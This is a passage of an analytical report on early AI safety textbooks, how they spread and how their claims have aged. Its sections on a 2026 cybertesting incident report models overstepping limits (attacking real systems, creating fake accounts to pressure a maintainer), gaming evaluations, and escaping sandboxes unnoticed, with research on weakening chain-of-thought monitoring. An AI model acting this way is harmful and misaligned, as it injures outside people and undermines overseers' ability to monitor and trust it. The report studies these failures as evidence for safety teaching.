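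### Use beyond teaching

At least one policy project has built on the *Atlas*. *AI safety solutions mapping*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, describes GRASP, a scheme that links AI risks to tools for dealing with them. Its organisers say it builds on both the *Atlas* and the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large database of risks from earlier publications. A school of government in Dubai runs GRASP, and the organisers hope to add it to the OECD's catalogue of tools.

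This is weaker evidence of influence than it sounds. CeSIA, which publishes the *Atlas*, supervises the technical side of GRASP and designed its system of risks and solutions. Its staff in effect reused their own organisation's work, though they had persuaded others to join them. The post also has a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily those of the OECD.

It is also uncertain what GRASP reused from the *Atlas*. GRASP sorts risks into eight areas, including discrimination, misinformation, privacy and loss of control, while the *Atlas* has three categories. The eight areas look more like those of the MIT repository. GRASP may have mainly borrowed the *Atlas*'s practice of listing remedies beside the risks they address, which a policymaker could find very useful without learning the three categories.

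### How much depends on the authors

The documented adoption of both books depends heavily on the people who wrote them. The over 500 students in the Center for AI Safety's course and the *Atlas* figures for early 2025 add up to about 970 people. About 850 of them, or nearly nine in ten, were in programmes that an author or an author's organisation had founded or ran. The total mixes annual and running counts, and the true share is probably lower because authors can count their own students more easily than anyone else's.

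This is normal in a new field, and Watson and Conway both taught their own material first. It is also normal for a foundation to fund a field before universities do. The Rockefeller Foundation supported molecular biology from the 1930s, and one of its directors, Warren Weaver, popularised the name. Cybernetics began similarly, with ten conferences between 1946 and 1953 that the Macy Foundation paid for. Universities and governments then took over most of the cost of molecular biology, but they rarely did so for cybernetics in the West.

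Universities quickly took up Mead and Conway's method, whereas the *Atlas* and Hendrycks's book have spread mainly through online courses, bootcamps and student groups. These can keep a book in use for years without a university department, but when their organisers graduate or change jobs, their successors may prefer BlueDot's reading list.

Philanthropic money is now reaching universities too. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds a centre at Carnegie Mellon called CoRe Safe AI, which works on conceptual questions about future systems. Below the teaching assistant's article about Harvard, a grantmaker from "cG", presumably the same funder, invited other universities to run Barak's seminar and said they might help with administrative costs. The organisation that paid for much of the *Atlas* may also pay for courses that don't use it. This should somewhat reassure anyone who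 fears that donors will impose a single textbook on the field, although relying on one dominant funder raises other concerns.

Ashby had a textbook but few departments to teach it. AI safety may be developing the other way round, as Harvard, Stanford and Pennsylvania already offer courses taught without the textbooks. Their teachers may need the textbooks more if classes grow. Harvard's teaching assistant doubted that the seminar would have gone as well with undergraduates, because it relied on students who wanted to learn and could cope with vague instructions. A lecturer with 300 second-year students and two assistants can't ask each group to reproduce a research paper, and would find the slides and discussion questions that come with Hendrycks's book much more useful.

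## Keeping a textbook current when its subject changes quickly

A lecturer who builds a large course around a textbook will probably use it for several years, during which researchers may change their minds about some of its contents. A view that was generally accepted when a chapter was written in 2024 could have few supporters by 2026, and students would have no way to tell.

Textbooks in two other fast-moving subjects differ in how often they were revised. *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, covers neural networks with many layers and never had a second edition. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, published *Security Engineering* in 2001 and revised it in 2008 and 2020.

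### Deep learning before the transformer

In June 2017, about seven months after *Deep Learning* appeared, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Until then, most neural networks for language were recurrent, meaning they processed one word at a time and carried forward a summary of the earlier words. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, using an operation called attention. This suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, so companies could train transformers on far more text.

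| Part of *Deep Learning* | Main contents | How it has aged |
|---|---|---|
| Basics (chapters 2–5) | Linear algebra, probability, numerical methods, how models learn from data | Nearly all still standard |
| Modern practices (chapters 6–12) | Training methods, ways to stop a model from memorising its data, convolutional and recurrent networks, applications | Mostly still useful, but recurrent networks have lost their central place in language |
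| Research (chapters 13–20) | Autoencoders, Boltzmann machines, approximate inference, generative models | Much of it now interests only specialists |

Goodfellow and his co-authors tried to tell readers which material might change by describing the methods in the second part of their book as established and essentially solved, and those in the third as more speculative. The third part did age worst. It has several chapters on Boltzmann machines, an older kind of generative network that few people now use, and on the mathematics for training them. But the chapter on recurrent networks, which has also dated, was in the second part.

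Being close to the research helped the authors include some of the ideas that later took over, but it didn't help them judge which would matter most. Attention gets only a short passage in the applications chapter, as a way to improve machine translation, even though Bengio had helped invent it in 2014. The ancestor of the diffusion models that now generate most AI images gets a few lines near the end. Goodfellow's invention, the generative adversarial network, has its own section, though diffusion models have since largely replaced it.

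Even basic material needed correcting. Textbook authors had taught that a model's errors on new data first fall and then rise as the model becomes more flexible. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues published evidence that the errors can fall again once a model is large enough.

Other authors updated the material in new textbooks. Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023) and a 2024 textbook by Christopher and Hugh Bishop both have chapters on transformers and diffusion models but none on recurrent networks. Both still cover gradient descent, convolutional networks and much else from the first half of the 2016 book. Hendrycks's list of recommendations for advanced readers includes the 2016 book and a 2022 paper on training large language models, which is a sensible way to use a textbook that is only partly out of date.

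### Security engineering and its case record

Anderson's textbook grew out of his research on fraud. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), he examined how thieves took money from cash machines. He found that most frauds came from mistakes in implementation and management, whereas banks had mainly worried about experts breaking their codes. One brand of machine had a test feature that paid out ten banknotes to anyone who typed a particular 14-digit sequence. A bank printed the sequence in its branch manual, and three years later it had a sudden run of thefts.

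Anderson complained that engineers rarely heard about such failures because the organisations responsible kept them secret, whereas investigators publish reports on plane crashes. *Security Engineering* partly filled this gap with cases involving banks, electricity meters, nuclear weapons and package seals.

Ross Anderson's method in *Security Engineering* stayed the same through all three editions. He described what a system was supposed to protect, how people had defeated it, and what its designers had missed. Chapters on protocols, access control, cryptography, banking, nuclear command and biometrics also appear in both the 2001 and 2020 editions.

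New kinds of failure prompted most of Anderson's additions. In the second edition, he broadened the chapter on passwords to cover psychology and usability, because criminals had learned to trick people into giving their passwords away. He also added a chapter on economics. He had noticed that British banks could often blame customers for disputed withdrawals, while American banks usually had to refund them, and he argued that British banks had grown careless as a result. By 2020 he had added a chapter on who the attackers are, which drew on Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance. He had also added more material on cars and other products whose software needs security updates for decades.

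The book grew from about 600 pages to more than 1,200, and readers waited twelve years for the third edition. Anderson shortened the wait a little by posting draft chapters online for comment.

Old material stays useful longer in a security textbook than in one on deep learning. Readers can still learn from an account of a 1990 fraud how a bank lost money, whatever machines banks use now. A chapter on recurrent networks is still correct, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to build a language model. AI safety has both kinds of material. A description of the best way to monitor a model may be obsolete within a year, while a good account of why monitoring failed could be worth reading for decades.

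### Stable frameworks or a changing text

Hendrycks tried to keep his book from going out of date by choosing older material. The Center for AI Safety advertised its "time-tested, flexible frameworks", which it hoped would help readers adapt as the risks changed. Safety engineers have used the Swiss cheese model since about 1990, game theorists have studied the prisoner's dilemma since 1950, and new language models will not make either idea false. Because the print edition is fixed, a lecturer can also assign page 155 and know what every student will read.

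However, these frameworks held up when tested in other subjects, and they can remain sound while the author's judgment about how they apply to AI goes out of date. The AI examples also age faster than the frameworks. Hendrycks illustrates deception with a program that played the board game Diplomacy and a simulated claw that only seemed to grasp a ball. Both are still good illustrations, but students in 2026 may not see how they relate to an agent that works unsupervised for hours.

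A fixed text also preserves mistakes. To show that language models can give false explanations of their answers, Hendrycks describes researchers who fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always (a). He seems to mean a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who put such questions in the model's prompt instead of retraining it. The mistake hardly affects his argument, but it will stay in every printed copy, and under the licence nobody else may share a corrected version.

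Grey and Segerie revise the *Atlas* online. In their second application on Manifund, they called it "a big risk" that their content could become outdated faster than they could update it by hand. They estimated that a proper upgrade took at least 20 hours per section, with three to five sections in a chapter. Upgrading all nine chapters once would therefore take 540 to 900 hours, or roughly three to five months of full-time work. The project's only full-time employee also looked after the website.

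Grey and Segerie hoped that AI tools would let them keep the textbook current. By early 2025 they had started to build a system that analysed hundreds of papers, blog posts, podcast transcripts and policy reports at a time, but they had used it only for the chapter on evaluations and parts of the one on risks. One student liked the number of real examples and citations in the result, but this doesn't show that the tools summarised the sources correctly. When Grey and Segerie tried AI-generated audio, a person still had to check it for accuracy. They planned either to cover fewer topics or to ask for money to hire researchers and editors if the tools proved inadequate.

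Language models have improved greatly since then, so a similar system should now make far fewer mistakes when summarizing. Selection, which Fleck thought was a job for generalists, is harder to automate, and a person still has to decide which findings students need. A tool that picks whatever appears most often in the literature could give too much space to subjects that are easy to publish on, and readers might mistake its selection for the field's considered opinion.

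An online text lets authors correct errors within days and add new evidence before the next course starts. Camille Berger, the former seminar leader, considered this "a big plus". But these revisions also make the *Atlas* less reliable as a shared reference. In early 2025 its chapter on generalization drew mainly on a few papers from Google DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Grey and Segerie planned to add much broader research on why training favours some solutions over others, and to separate ideas that readers confused. Students who read the chapter before such a revision could learn different arguments from those who read it afterwards under the same title. A critic might also respond to a passage that has since been removed.

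Frequent revision can also hide changes of mind. Kuhn described how textbooks are rewritten after a scientific revolution, but an online textbook can be rewritten this way at any time.

Dated versions would solve much of the problem. Aston Zhang and his co-authors number the releases of *Dive into Deep Learning*, a free online textbook, so a teacher can specify which release a course uses. The AI Safety Atlas website describes its content as open-source, so a determined reader could probably recover an old version, but few students would try.

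### Deception in a cybersecurity test

Two years of rapid progress have produced evidence on some of what students read in 2024. The best-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests new models. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in which the model had to hack into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

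AISI (2026) reported in October that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm followed.

Mythos 5's conduct supports Hendrycks's claim that an AI system may deceive people because deception helps with a task, even if nobody trained or told it to, and that this is especially likely when there is little oversight. His example was a program that learned to bluff in the board game Stratego. The fake accounts are a more worrying example because the maintainer, unlike a Stratego player, hadn't agreed to a game that involves bluffing.

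Mythos 5 behaved badly in a test, apparently to get the flag it was told to find. This is not evidence of deceptive alignment, because a deceptively aligned system would try to look trustworthy in a test. The test can't rule out a hidden goal either. Hendrycks warned that behavioural tests alone cannot deal with deceptive alignment. Nothing in 2026 contradicts him, but almost nothing could, since he was describing the limits of behavioural evidence. A claim like this can stay current even if researchers learn little about whether the danger is real.

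Hendrycks also expected that more intelligent systems would be better at gaming evaluations, or getting high scores without doing what the evaluators wanted. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. According to AISI's account of one case, a configuration error had made the exercise impossible, and the model kept trying to cheat. It eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

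Cheating is clearly common, but the trend is less clear. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software projects more often than the company's earlier models. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour is hard to interpret. Hendrycks was right that capable models can game evaluations. He gave students less help with whether better training can reduce the models' tendency to do so.

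### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Both textbooks were cautious in 2024 about using it to check what a model intends. Hendrycks warned that a model's explanation of its answer can be plausible but false. A draft of the *Atlas* treated written reasoning as a promising way to monitor AI systems, on the assumption that a model couldn't work out a catastrophic plan without writing any of it down.

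The evidence from Mythos 5 mostly supports Hendrycks. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated repeats of the July exercise. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also attacked in many situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in models from other companies. Invalid reasoning can still be faithful, though. People act on bad arguments, and Mythos 5 may have acted on the one it wrote down.

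The assumption in the *Atlas* draft has become weaker. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes, according to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The assumption may still hold for now, because a 40-minute mathematics problem is much simpler than a plan to take over the world, but a teacher could no longer present it as safe.

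Researchers' advice on monitoring models' written reasoning changed quickly. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called written reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offered some reassurance, because a model that can't control what it writes will find it hard to hide its intentions there. By December, AISI was reporting that recent models were better at leaving out specified content on request, though they still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. A textbook that went to press in spring 2026 with OpenAI's result would have needed a correction before the end of the year.

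AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also covered monitors that check only a model's actions. Researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, according to 凤凰网科技, while earlier models had stayed below 15%. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. Researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

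These results concern what a model can do when asked to escape, and they don't show that it would try on its own. Even so, they surprised specialists. In May 2026 AISI drew on 25 expert interviews for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report on how oversight might deteriorate. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected.

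### Competition between developers

Hendrycks argued that competition pushes companies and countries to build AI quickly and neglect risks that threaten everyone. That pressure has probably increased since 2024. In 2026 AISI compared leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. On hacking tasks, two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, and a company with a shorter lead has more to lose if it slows down.

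It is harder to show that the pressure has made companies careless. Anthropic and OpenAI both published results in 2026 that made their own models look less safe, and researchers from rival companies worked together on the 2025 paper about chains of thought.

Written reasoning may offer a better test of the claim. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing it down. Better prediction is one of the main things companies compete on. A company that gave up some of it to keep its models easy to monitor would bear the whole disadvantage, while everyone would share the benefit. This is the collective action problem that Hendrycks teaches, in a form he couldn't have described in 2024. The finding gives a lecturer a much more specific example than an arms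 race, though it doesn't show that any company has knowingly made the trade.

His older frameworks therefore hold up fairly well under these checks. The statements that most need revision are about what current models can do, and such statements are easier to keep current in the *Atlas*.

### The beginning of a case record

In 1993 Anderson had to piece together his cases from organisations that would have preferred not to discuss them. AI safety researchers now have several detailed public accounts of failures. AISI first disclosed the July events in its *Incident Report*, and AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of the model's conduct on 23 October. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has investigated another incident, involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face.

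Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking evaluations. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, then discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

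Researchers can rerun these cases, whereas Anderson, studying bank fraud, couldn't repeat a cash machine theft with a different manual in the branch. AISI could put the same model back in a copy of the July exercise, change one detail and see whether it still attacked. The model may behave differently if it suspects a simulation, but Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even then.

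The cases would also make good exercises for Hendrycks's chapter on safety engineering. Students could use the Swiss cheese model to look for the holes in each layer of defense in the July incident. AISI had left internet access on, the hacking safeguards were off, and the security team noticed the problem only when unusual data transfers left the research systems. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default. Students could learn this without settling why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, which would require the alignment investigations.

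This case record is still much narrower than Anderson's. The July incident and all four of Anthropic's happened in hacking tests with safeguards off, and they involved models from one company. The investigators were mostly examining their own tests or products. A textbook built on these cases would teach a good deal about agents that exceed their instructions while hacking, but very little about flattering chatbots or biased decisions. Anderson could compare a bank with an electricity meter and a nuclear weapon. To make comparisons that broad, AI safety authors would need reports from the hospitals, banks and offices that use AI every day, and many of those organisations have the same reasons to keep quiet that Anderson's banks had.

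## How far past textbooks can predict influence

Anderson's *Security Engineering* stayed useful for about twenty years, but its cases may not be the reason, so an AI safety textbook built on well-documented failures might not last as long. Checking this would require finding other textbooks full of good cases and seeing how many of them lasted, which is difficult because few people write about textbooks that failed.

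### The textbooks nobody remembers

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Suppose authors in young fields wrote 100 first textbooks, and 20 had a large influence. Historians later write about 15 of those 20 and three of the other 80. Someone who reads the histories will find 15 successes among 18 books and conclude that a first textbook has an 83% chance of shaping its field, when the real figure is 20%.

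The bias also distorts explanations of why books succeed. If 12 of the 15 celebrated books and 64 of the 80 unsuccessful ones had good exercises, the share would be 80% in both groups, so good exercises would not predict success. Someone who looked only at the celebrated books could mistake the exercises for a cause of their success.

Neisser, Watson, Sutton and Barto, and Mead and Conway all wrote in fields that flourished. Mead and Conway's book is a natural choice for showing what exercises can do, because its exercises had a large effect. Ashby's field did badly, but his textbook is still famous. Thomas Verner Moore's *Cognitive psychology* of 1939 is closer to forgotten, though historians might never have gone back to it if Neisser hadn't used the same title.

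Some evidence exists for ordinary books, but it covers every kind of assigned reading, not only textbooks. Open Syllabus, a project that began at Columbia University, collects reading lists from university websites. It uses the number of times teachers assign a text as a proxy for its influence, according to Open Culture's *The Open Syllabus Project Gathers 1,000,000 Syllabi from Universities* (2016). *What a Million Syllabuses Can Teach Us*, The Living Library's excerpt of an article by the project's organisers, reports that the first million lists mentioned about 933,000 works. Nearly half of these appeared only once, while Plato's *Republic* appeared 3,500 times.

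Even these figures overstate how often the average book is assigned, because the 933,000 works exclude any that no teacher assigned. The figures also cover novels and journal articles, so they don't give the failure rate of first textbooks. They do suggest that a book known to be assigned in a handful of courses is doing better than most.

### An earlier book on AI safety

A less celebrated precedent within AI safety is *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, which Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, edited in 2018. Its publisher, CRC Press, calls it the first edited volume on making advanced AI safe and secure. Eleven of its 28 chapters are influential older pieces, starting with a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy. Academics wrote the other 17 for the book.

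CRC Press told readers they could take the chapters of Yampolskiy's anthology in any order or skip some, which spared him many of the decisions that Hendrycks, Grey and LaCroix later had to make. In one chapter, the futurist Ray Kurzweil argues that intelligence can't be controlled and that people should instead foster good values in society. In another, Nate Soares describes how a machine might learn from labelled examples what people value. An anthology can include both without anyone deciding which deserves more of a student's time.

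Reviewers disagreed about how well the book's parts fitted together. A reviewer for the journal *International Affairs*, whom CRC Press quotes, found them "well integrated". In *Book review AI safety and security*, a LessWrong reader liked the older essays, which often cite one another, but thought three of the new chapters hardly addressed AI safety and a fourth could have been about any highly destructive weapon. Another reviewer quoted by CRC Press considered the book best suited to specialists.

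The anthology doesn't seem to have had much influence on teaching. LaCroix later looked for a suitable textbook for his course and found none, according to Durham University's *New book delves into the ethical dilemmas of using AI* (2025). *AI Safety*, a 2024 paper by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, begins with references to Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, Stuart Russell and Brian Christian for background on AI risk and alignment, but not to Yampolskiy's volume. One paper is weak evidence, and philosophers may have preferred less technical books, since the publisher's catalogue describes Yampolskiy's as written from the point of view of computer science.

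Not all of this is the book's fault. Universities offered hardly any regular courses on alignment even in early 2024, so an excellent textbook would have been used in almost no classrooms in 2018. Citations may also miss some of the book's influence. For example, it reprints Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that almost any advanced AI system would try to protect and improve itself, and a researcher who first read the argument there would probably cite the original.

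### Measuring influence

Testing a forecast about the AI safety textbooks requires deciding what to measure, such as citations in research, places on syllabuses, the spread of a book's terms, or later books that copy its structure.

Citation totals depend heavily on the rules for counting. In 2026 Rankless' *Dan Hendrycks*, a profile based on the bibliographic database OpenAlex, listed 15,200 citations for 108 papers. It also gave a stricter count, limited to citations from indexed papers that had themselves been cited, of 637 citations for 12 papers, about 4% of the larger total. Rankless doesn't list the textbook's citations separately. The profile's main topics are robustness and anomaly detection, so most of the citations are probably to Hendrycks's technical papers.

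A separate citation count for the textbook would probably be too low. Researchers can cite the website, the 2024 preprint or the print edition dated 2025, so an index can easily split the book into several records. The suggested citation in Hendrycks (2024), *AI Fundamentals*, combines the print publisher with the earlier year. People who use the *Atlas* might cite the whole site, a chapter, or one of the papers that grew out of it. A count in 2026 would be early for LaCroix's book. Reviews by the philosophers Humphreys (2026), in *Book Review*, and Nyrup came out in March and June 2026, about a year after the book.

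Citation counts also give every citation the same weight. Roytburg and Miller used Hendrycks's textbook to help decide which papers were about AI safety, which affected their whole study. A citation index counts that use the same as a passing mention in a paper's introduction.

Syllabus counts are an imperfect measure of influence. According to Open Syllabus' *About OS*, the most frequently taught title in one recent version of its data was *A Manual for Writers of Term Papers, Theses, and Dissertations*. Few people would call it the most influential book in the university. Open Syllabus also counts suggested reading the same as required reading.

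Timing is a bigger problem for the AI safety books. Open Syllabus' *Spring 2026 Update* (2026) reports 32.9 million syllabuses, but the collection has the most for 2021, three years before Hendrycks released his textbook. If this lag of about five years continues, coverage of courses taught in 2026 won't be at its fullest until around 2031. According to Open Syllabus' *Dataset Documentation*, about 75% of the collection comes from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, so it covers countries such as France and Japan less well. It also leaves out bootcamps and student groups, which had most of the *Atlas*'s known readers in early 2025.

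The spread of a term is useful evidence of a book's influence only if the term started with the book. According to the University of Louisville's *Q&A* (2024), Yampolskiy coined "AI safety" in a 2011 publication, so the term's popularity can't be due entirely to his 2018 volume. Hendrycks's four sources of risk were already in a 2023 paper, and the three categories in the *Atlas* closely resemble those of the International AI Safety Report. LaCroix's "structural definition" would be much easier to trace. A researcher could therefore have the best evidence of influence for the book with the most unusual vocabulary, even if the others had influenced more people.

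When later authors copy a book's structure, they accept its definition of the subject and its order of topics. Such copying is probably the most convincing of the four measures of influence, but it can take decades to appear.

### A textbook that outlived its course

Harold Abelson and Gerald Jay Sussman wrote *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, with Julie Sussman, for an introductory course at MIT. They wanted to teach engineers how to manage large, complex problems, and treated a programming language as a way for people to express ideas to one another. MIT Libraries' *Year 125* (2011) describes the course and book as central to MIT's programme from the early 1980s until well into the 2000s.

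Other universities had dropped the approach sooner. Felleisen, Findler and colleagues (2004) wrote in *The Structure and Interpretation of the Computer Science Curriculum* that courses based on the book appeared around the world and then "quickly disappeared again". They blamed shortcomings in the book and the quirks of Scheme, the small programming language it used. They were promoting a rival textbook, *How to Design Programs*, so they had a reason to stress these faults. But they also credited Abelson and Sussman with radically changing how people thought about introductory courses, and they kept the idea of teaching beginners to build programs mainly from functions.

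At a conference in March 2009, Sussman explained why MIT had switched from Scheme to Python. A programmer who was there paraphrased the talk from memory in *Why MIT now uses python instead of scheme for its undergraduate CS program* (2009). When Sussman helped create Scheme in the 1970s, programmers built large systems from small pieces that they fully understood. By about the 1990s, they were using components too large for anyone to understand completely, and had to experiment to find out what those components did. MIT chose Python, perhaps because it had a good library for controlling robots. Sussman still insisted that the book's ideas were as important as ever.

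John DeNero's *Composing Programs*, a textbook for a course at Berkeley, is better evidence of the influence of Abelson and Sussman's book than their own judgment of it. DeNero acknowledges that his text started as lecture notes based on their book, and he writes in the "Getting Started" section that it "borrows heavily" from theirs. He uses Python instead of Scheme, but a student can still learn much of the older book's approach from his without opening the original.

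DeNero could do this because Abelson and Sussman had licensed their text for adaptation and reuse. Others could later adapt the open-source *Atlas* in the same way. Hendrycks's licence forbids sharing adaptations, so anyone who wanted to update his book after he stopped revising it would have to write a new one.

### Scoring the precedents

The table scores ten precedents on how closely they resembled the AI safety textbooks as a group, not on their quality. For each feature, a score of 2 means that a precedent was much like those textbooks, 1 somewhat like them, and 0 hardly like them at all.

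| Precedent | Prior agreement | Shared formalism | Checkable exercises | Independent institutions | Speed of change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby, 1956 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Watson, 1965 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Neisser, 1967 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| *Curriculum 68* | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Mead and Conway, 1980 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Abelson and Sussman, 1985 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
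| Hennessy and Patterson, 1990 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sutton and Barto, 1998 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anderson, 2001 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Prior agreement among AI safety researchers covered a list of problems but not definitions or estimates of risk. Ashby and *Curriculum 68* score 2 because people in both fields shared topics but disagreed about what the subject was. Neisser scores 1 because he had a firmer body of experimental results, and Mead and Conway score 1 because hardly anyone had used their method. Four other books also score 1. Hennessy and Patterson taught accepted engineering alongside a disputed design, the last part of Goodfellow's book was openly speculative, Anderson blamed bank fraud on mistakes that banks had paid little attention to, and Abelson and Sussman taught known ideas in an unusual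 way. Watson's book and Sutton and Barto's score 0 because researchers had already settled most of the main ideas.

AI safety has no shared formalism. Neisser didn't have one either, and Anderson's book depends on a way of examining failures, so both score 2. Watson scores 1 for principles that were exact but not mathematical, and *Curriculum 68* scores 1 for including a lot of mathematics without a unifying framework. The other six score 0 because they use a common notation, set of rules or programming language throughout.

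The AI safety textbooks offer few exercises with definite answers. Anderson scores 2 because a student can prove that an attack works but not that a system is secure. Neisser and Watson score 1 because a student could check their claims only by repeating experiments. Readers of the other seven could calculate an answer, run a program or test a chip, so those books score 0.

The AI safety textbooks have so far depended heavily on their authors' programmes. Ashby scores 2 because cybernetics had few departments. *Curriculum 68* scores 1 because computer science departments were new but multiplying. Mead and Conway also score 1 because Conway had to build a teaching network before universities took over. The other seven score 0 because established departments could teach from their books.

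Parts of the AI safety textbooks went out of date within two years. Only Goodfellow's book scores 2 here, because the transformer arrived soon after it. *Curriculum 68* scores 1 because it needed a successor within ten years, and Watson's book scores 1 because an exception to his central dogma appeared five years later. Chips improved quickly, but Mead and Conway's rules and Hennessy and Patterson's equation still worked, so both books score 1. Anderson's book also scores 1 because it had to add new kinds of failure but kept its method. The books by Neisser, Ashby, Sutton and Barto, and Abelson and Sussman score 0 because most of what they taught changed slowly.

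With equal weights, Anderson's book is the closest match, but only by one point. Other reasonable weights produce other winners:

| Weighting | Closest match | Next closest |
|---|---|---|
| All five features equal | Anderson, 6 | *Curriculum 68*, 5 |
| Formalism and exercises averaged into one feature | *Curriculum 68*, 4.5 | Anderson and Ashby, 4 |
| Prior agreement counts three times | *Curriculum 68*, 9 | Anderson and Ashby, 8 |
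| Institutions count three times | Ashby, 8 | *Curriculum 68*, 7 |
| Speed of change counts five times | Goodfellow, 11 | Anderson, 10 |

There is a good argument for averaging the scores for formalism and exercises. A shared formalism makes it much easier to write problems with definite answers, so counting the two separately partly counts the same thing twice. If they are averaged, Anderson no longer ranks first.

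These matches lead to very different forecasts. Anderson's book went through three editions, and most doctoral institutions soon taught something like the courses in *Curriculum 68*. Universities created few departments for Ashby's readers, and newer textbooks replaced much of Goodfellow's within about eight years. Someone who already expected the AI safety books to succeed or fail could choose weights that support that view.

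Ten cases are too few to determine which weights are right. Cybernetics, the subject of Ashby's textbook, is the only field of the ten that failed to establish itself, so anything unusual about it will look like the cause of the failure. In the table, its score for institutions is what stands out. The Soviet experience supports institutions as the explanation, but a second failed field might well suggest a different one.

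### What no precedent covers

Hendrycks's book and the *Atlas* were free online from the start. Abelson and Sussman's book is a partial precedent, since MIT OpenCourseWare's readings page links to a free copy, but students had been buying that book for years. Teachers assigned free textbooks and other open titles in just over 2% of American classes, according to Open Syllabus' *OER Update for 2024*. Its *OER Update for 2025* puts the growth in free textbooks at about 15% a year. Much of this growth comes from colleges replacing commercial textbooks to save students money. AI safety has no expensive standard textbook to replace, so being free may help a textbook less in this field.

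Free access also makes readers harder to count. Open Syllabus reports that a panel of open data providers estimated that 86% of their traffic came from bots. If the same were true of a free textbook's website, only 140 of every 1,000 visits would be by people.

Some of those bots may be collecting text for AI systems, which students now learn from directly. DeNero lists an AI tool, along with friends and instructors, as a source of help when a program fails, but he also tells beginners to turn off the AI features in their editor. A student who asks a chatbot about deceptive alignment could get an answer that mixes Hendrycks, the *Atlas* and old forum posts without naming any of them. Fleck worried that textbooks turn an author's judgment into a fact, and such an answer would also leave out the author's name. The books might then have a large influence that no citation or syllabus would show.

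An AI safety textbook may also become training data for the kind of model it describes. Psychology textbooks are a closer precedent for this than Mead and Conway's chip design textbook, because psychology students read about people like themselves. Training on detailed accounts of safety tests might make a model better at recognising such tests, in which case the textbook would have changed the models it describes.

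Companies did important research in earlier fields too. Conway worked at Xerox, and the transformer came from Google. But Conway used her position to let students make their own chips, whereas AI companies decide how much outsiders can learn about their strongest models. Their researchers could agree on a way to test or train these models long before a textbook author hears about it. These researchers could also be a textbook's most important readers. If ten engineers at one company changed how they check for proxy gaming after reading Hendrycks, this might matter more than another thousand students reading the book, and the four measures probably wouldn't detect it.
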